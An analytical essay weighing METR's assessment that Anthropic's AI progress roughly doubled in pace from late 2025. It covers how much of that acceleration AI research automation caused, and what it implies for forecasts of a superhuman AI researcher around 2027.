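The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

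The interval understates the uncertainty, because METR's other ways of analysing the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Brinsa attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

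Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Seeing the redacted evidence might not resolve the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

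METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### Separating AI from other causes

METR looked at Anthropic's training compute and was confident that faster growth in it had not caused the acceleration. If C grows at its old rate while capabilities improve faster, the extra growth in effective compute has to come from S. Suppose software normally supplies a fraction q of progress and now improves s times as fast. Overall progress is then faster by a factor of

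A = q × s + (1 − q)

If A is 2, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast when q is two thirds and 3 times as fast when q is a half. Cotra gives the same range.

This calculation can't separate AI's contribution from other causes of better software, such as hiring, more experiments or a new training method. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Its reasons are redacted. It thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

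Attributing 80% of the measured increase to AI gives an acceleration of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which is also the AI Futures Project's figure for the acceleration due to AI alone. Using the estimate for all developers instead gives about 1.3. Greenblatt's rule, in which software accounts for two thirds of progress and labour has an exponent of 0.55, converts each figure into the uplift that researchers would need to produce it.

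| Acceleration of progress due to AI | Basis | Speed of software progress | Serial uplift for all researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Greenblatt's estimate of uplift in April 2026 | 1.3 | 1.55 |
| 1.3 | 80% of the increase for all developers | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.7 | 80% of the increase for Anthropic | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 | A doubling caused entirely by AI | 2.5 | 5.3 |

The uplifts in the last column are enough to start the acceleration, but diminishing returns mean that sustaining it takes larger ones. Cotra starts from an uplift of 4 to 9 for a doubling, and thinks Anthropic may need about 10 after several months of faster progress. She notes that staff informally report an uplift of about 12 with internal models.

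That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the reported figure fits METR's only if diminishing returns have already offset a large part of the gain. Without diminishing returns, an uplift of 12 would make overall progress about three times as fast under Greenblatt's rule. The staff may also be exaggerating, as in the earlier surveys. METR's pilot, described earlier, provides some independent evidence that uplift rose quickly in 2026. People using Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6, though only on one easily checked task.

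Experiment compute is the most important omission from this calculation. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Tadepalli argues that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after accounting for the extra chips that faster researchers use for experiments. A rough version of the calculation assumes that experiment compute rises in proportion to uplift. Under Greenblatt's rule, labour then accounts for only 55% of the gain in software progress on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives 44%.

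Forecasts have to separate the contributions of AI research labour and experiment compute, because better AI can keep adding labour on a fixed stock of chips, while the contribution from experiment compute ends when the company can't get more chips. One could still credit AI with the whole 80%, since the company would have had less reason to buy the chips without the uplift. Tadepalli's argument depends on how much Anthropic's experiment compute grew, which outsiders don't know.

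### The Mythos jump

Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first clear sign of a break in Anthropic's trend. The company had fitted a line through the scores of eight earlier models, ending with Opus 4.6, and that line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of schedule. The next model, Opus 4.7, was one point above the line, within the margin of error.

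Anthropic credited the jump to human research. This is plausible because any AI that helped build Mythos Preview had to be an older and weaker model. Anthropic's staff had put the average uplift from Opus 4.6 at 2.5, which makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast by Greenblatt's rule, and even that was probably an overestimate. An uplift of that size over a few months could explain only part of a five-month lead.

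A human-made jump is compatible with METR's 80%, since METR was describing the causes of the acceleration in October, not over the whole year before it. But such a jump would limit how much AI can have contributed over the year. Anthropic gained 29 points in the year, about 14 more than it would have at the old pace of 15. If the 5.8 points of the jump came from people, AI can account for at most about 60% of those extra points, assuming the two sets of scores are on the same scale. Without the jump, the pace is about 1.5 times the old one.

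dprkay reached a similar figure by replotting METR's data with a jump at Mythos Preview and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, which fits quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to help with research, gives 1.69. dprkay's tentative conclusion is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached METR's factor of 2 only recently. If so, the acceleration is still increasing, which would be worse news for anyone hoping for a slow takeoff than a steady doubling since late 2025.

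The case against a jump alone depends on the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz says these scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. The scores are few and not fully independent. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public models and score within two points of them, so dprkay suspects that each is a version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart.

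### What forecasters had expected

In Kwa's model from February, if AI could do 40% of research tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 3, it could do about 58% of them by the end of October. Each remaining task would then get 2.4 times as much human labour as it would without AI. With an exponent on labour of 0.2, this would raise research effort by about 19%, far less than the doubling of software progress that the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 requires.

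Even the fastest combination in Kwa's ranges falls short of the measured acceleration. If AI started at 50% of tasks, 1/v is 1.5 and the exponent on labour is 0.35, software progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. These calculations leave out the extra growth in effective compute that automation causes, but at Kwa's central values that growth makes little difference over ten months. So either the acceleration due to AI is below 1.7, or labour matters more to research than Kwa assumed, or AI contributes to research in ways that his equations omit.

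Other forecasts were also too low. Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model put the chance of an acceleration due to AI of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. A month earlier, he and Lifland had estimated that AI was progressing at about 75% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and colleagues now calculate that acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of that scenario.

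Some people were less surprised. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment. He thinks anyone who had to change their views a lot had been too slow to believe what the companies were saying.

Whether the forecasts missed also depends on which estimate they are compared with. The analysis of all developers gives an acceleration due to AI of about 1.3, which is at the top of Greenblatt's range, so on that estimate it is hard to say that his forecast failed.

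### The new forecasts

The AI Futures Project did not have time to rebuild its model, so it filtered the existing one. The model runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain parameters. The project kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In the median remaining simulation, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027.

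Keeping only the simulations that also had an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates. This is because acceleration in the simulations that pass the first test typically grows faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

Beside the filtered model, they set several simpler extrapolations. Most of these assume that recent trends continue and ignore any further speedup from automation.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
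|---|---|
| Filtered model, with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extrapolated in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per index point, assuming no useful automation a year ago | July 2027 |
| Research uplift per index point, based on staff reports | December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
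| Labour uplift reported by staff, extrapolated exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Simple model by Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |

All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, with a 50% chance before 2029.

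The faster pace accounts for much of this change even without feedback. A threshold 30 points away on the index is two years off at 15 points a year but only about one year off at 29. This part of the update seems the most defensible, because it requires only that the measured pace lasts another year and that the threshold is in the right place.

The February 2027 date is much less convincing. In the median filtered simulation, AI's research taste matched a median researcher's by September 2026. METR's team found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers saw "signs of life". An AI with median taste that also codes far faster than people should probably have been doing more. The filter may therefore be selecting simulations that match the measured acceleration but are wrong about the AI capabilities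 behind it.

Filtering on 1.7 also treats a rough estimate as exact. Suppose an acceleration of at least 1.7 has a 4% chance in a model, and a result like METR's is five times as likely when the true value is that high as when it is lower. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to about 17%, so someone who trusted the model would conclude that the acceleration was still probably below 1.7. Someone who thought the model's equations were wrong would raise the probability further, but would then have less reason to rely on its filtered simulations for a date.

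The extrapolations don't provide much independent support. Most use data from Anthropic, several rely on reports from its staff, and all cover roughly the same year.

### Why the model was too slow

Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the parameters and the structure of their model, but reached no firm conclusion. The first of their leading candidates for change is how AI close to the automated-coder milestone affects coding. In their model and Kwa's, most of the gains from automation arrive when it is nearly complete, so a modest error in estimating how close it is to completion can produce a large error in the estimated present speedup.

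However, faster coding alone doesn't seem to be enough for an acceleration due to AI of 1.7, which requires an uplift of about 3.7 for all research labour. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding and AI helps with nothing else, Amdahl's law limits that uplift to 2. So either plentiful code can replace a good deal of other work, for example by letting researchers test ideas instead of thinking them through, or AI is also helping with the other work directly.

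Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, checks each link of the feedback loop for the error. A moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in research labour, so he now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed. The link from research effort to capability seems only a little stronger, because some recent gains came from reinforcement learning making progress easier. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of this second link by more, since the faster progress still needs an explanation.

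Davidson also thinks the result rules out the strictest views on compute bottlenecks. In the CES function described earlier, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour can only double research effort. An acceleration due to AI of 1.7 requires slightly more than a doubling. An elasticity of 0.83, which would limit the increase in research effort to 32-fold, remains entirely possible, so compute could still limit research a little later.

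This inference assumes that labour accelerated while compute did not. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew faster too, Anthropic's progress is much weaker evidence about whether labour can replace compute. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Davidson concludes that full automation will probably come much sooner than he had thought, while an intelligence explosion afterwards "still could go either way". He updates less on this than the AI Futures Project does, which seems right because a year in which compute grew is weak evidence about what would happen if compute were fixed.

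### One company or the whole industry

Progress at the frontier of the public index had already roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 and continued into November 2026, nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration happened at OpenAI. The slope for Anthropic's models did not roughly double until late 2025. Each company thus had one doubling, at different times, and the industry as a whole has not become four times as fast.

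On this view, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to AI agents doing research, since agents weren't good enough then. The study by Epoch AI supports part of the argument. It found slopes two to three times as steep for reasoning models, using data that end before most of the period METR measured. The rate of progress on an index can therefore double without much automation of research.

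METR's answer would presumably be in the redacted evidence. Its team saw Anthropic's figures for reinforcement learning and concluded that AI was sustaining the pace even if something else had started it. Readers have to take this conclusion on trust. At least one Anthropic researcher preferred a different explanation, which METR had to redact, disclosing only that it did not involve AI. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and that one of them ranked it above every other cause.

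More data should help to separate the explanations. A new training method adopted late would give a steeper line that stays straight, while feedback from AI research should make the line bend upwards. dprkay's reading of 2026 suggests some bending, but a single year of Anthropic's models isn't enough to distinguish the two shapes. Epoch AI had a longer series and still found that several kinds of accelerating curve predicted held-out scores about as well as two straight lines did.

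Revenue has a similar problem. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so the total would speed up even if neither company did, because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of it. For example, if 80% of revenue grows 3.5-fold and 20% grows 10-fold, the total grows 4.8-fold. With an even split, it grows 6.75-fold.

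The index's units are also open to question. dprkay suspects that such indices tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers train models in response to benchmarks. METR adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. A few faulty questions can therefore have a large effect on the newest models' scores, which could bias the measured acceleration in either direction.

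### Tasks without a clear answer

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how it relates to broader abilities. The November capability update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's collection. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

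Designing an evaluation is part of AI research and draws on the research taste that a superhuman AI researcher would need. Models that fail at it completely are unlikely to have the taste of a median researcher, though METR's staff are a demanding audience and internal models may do better. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

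METR's result matters even though AI does better on well-specified tasks than on tasks that need judgement. Much of AI research consists of making code faster or raising a measurable score, and AI can speed up that work while remaining poor at choosing what to study. Progress could stay at twice its old pace for some time this way. The forecasts for 2027 also require AI's judgement to improve about as quickly as the skills that AECI measures, because a company would not give up all its human researchers for AI that still depended on them to choose the problems. METR's tests don't yet show how quickly that judgement is improving.
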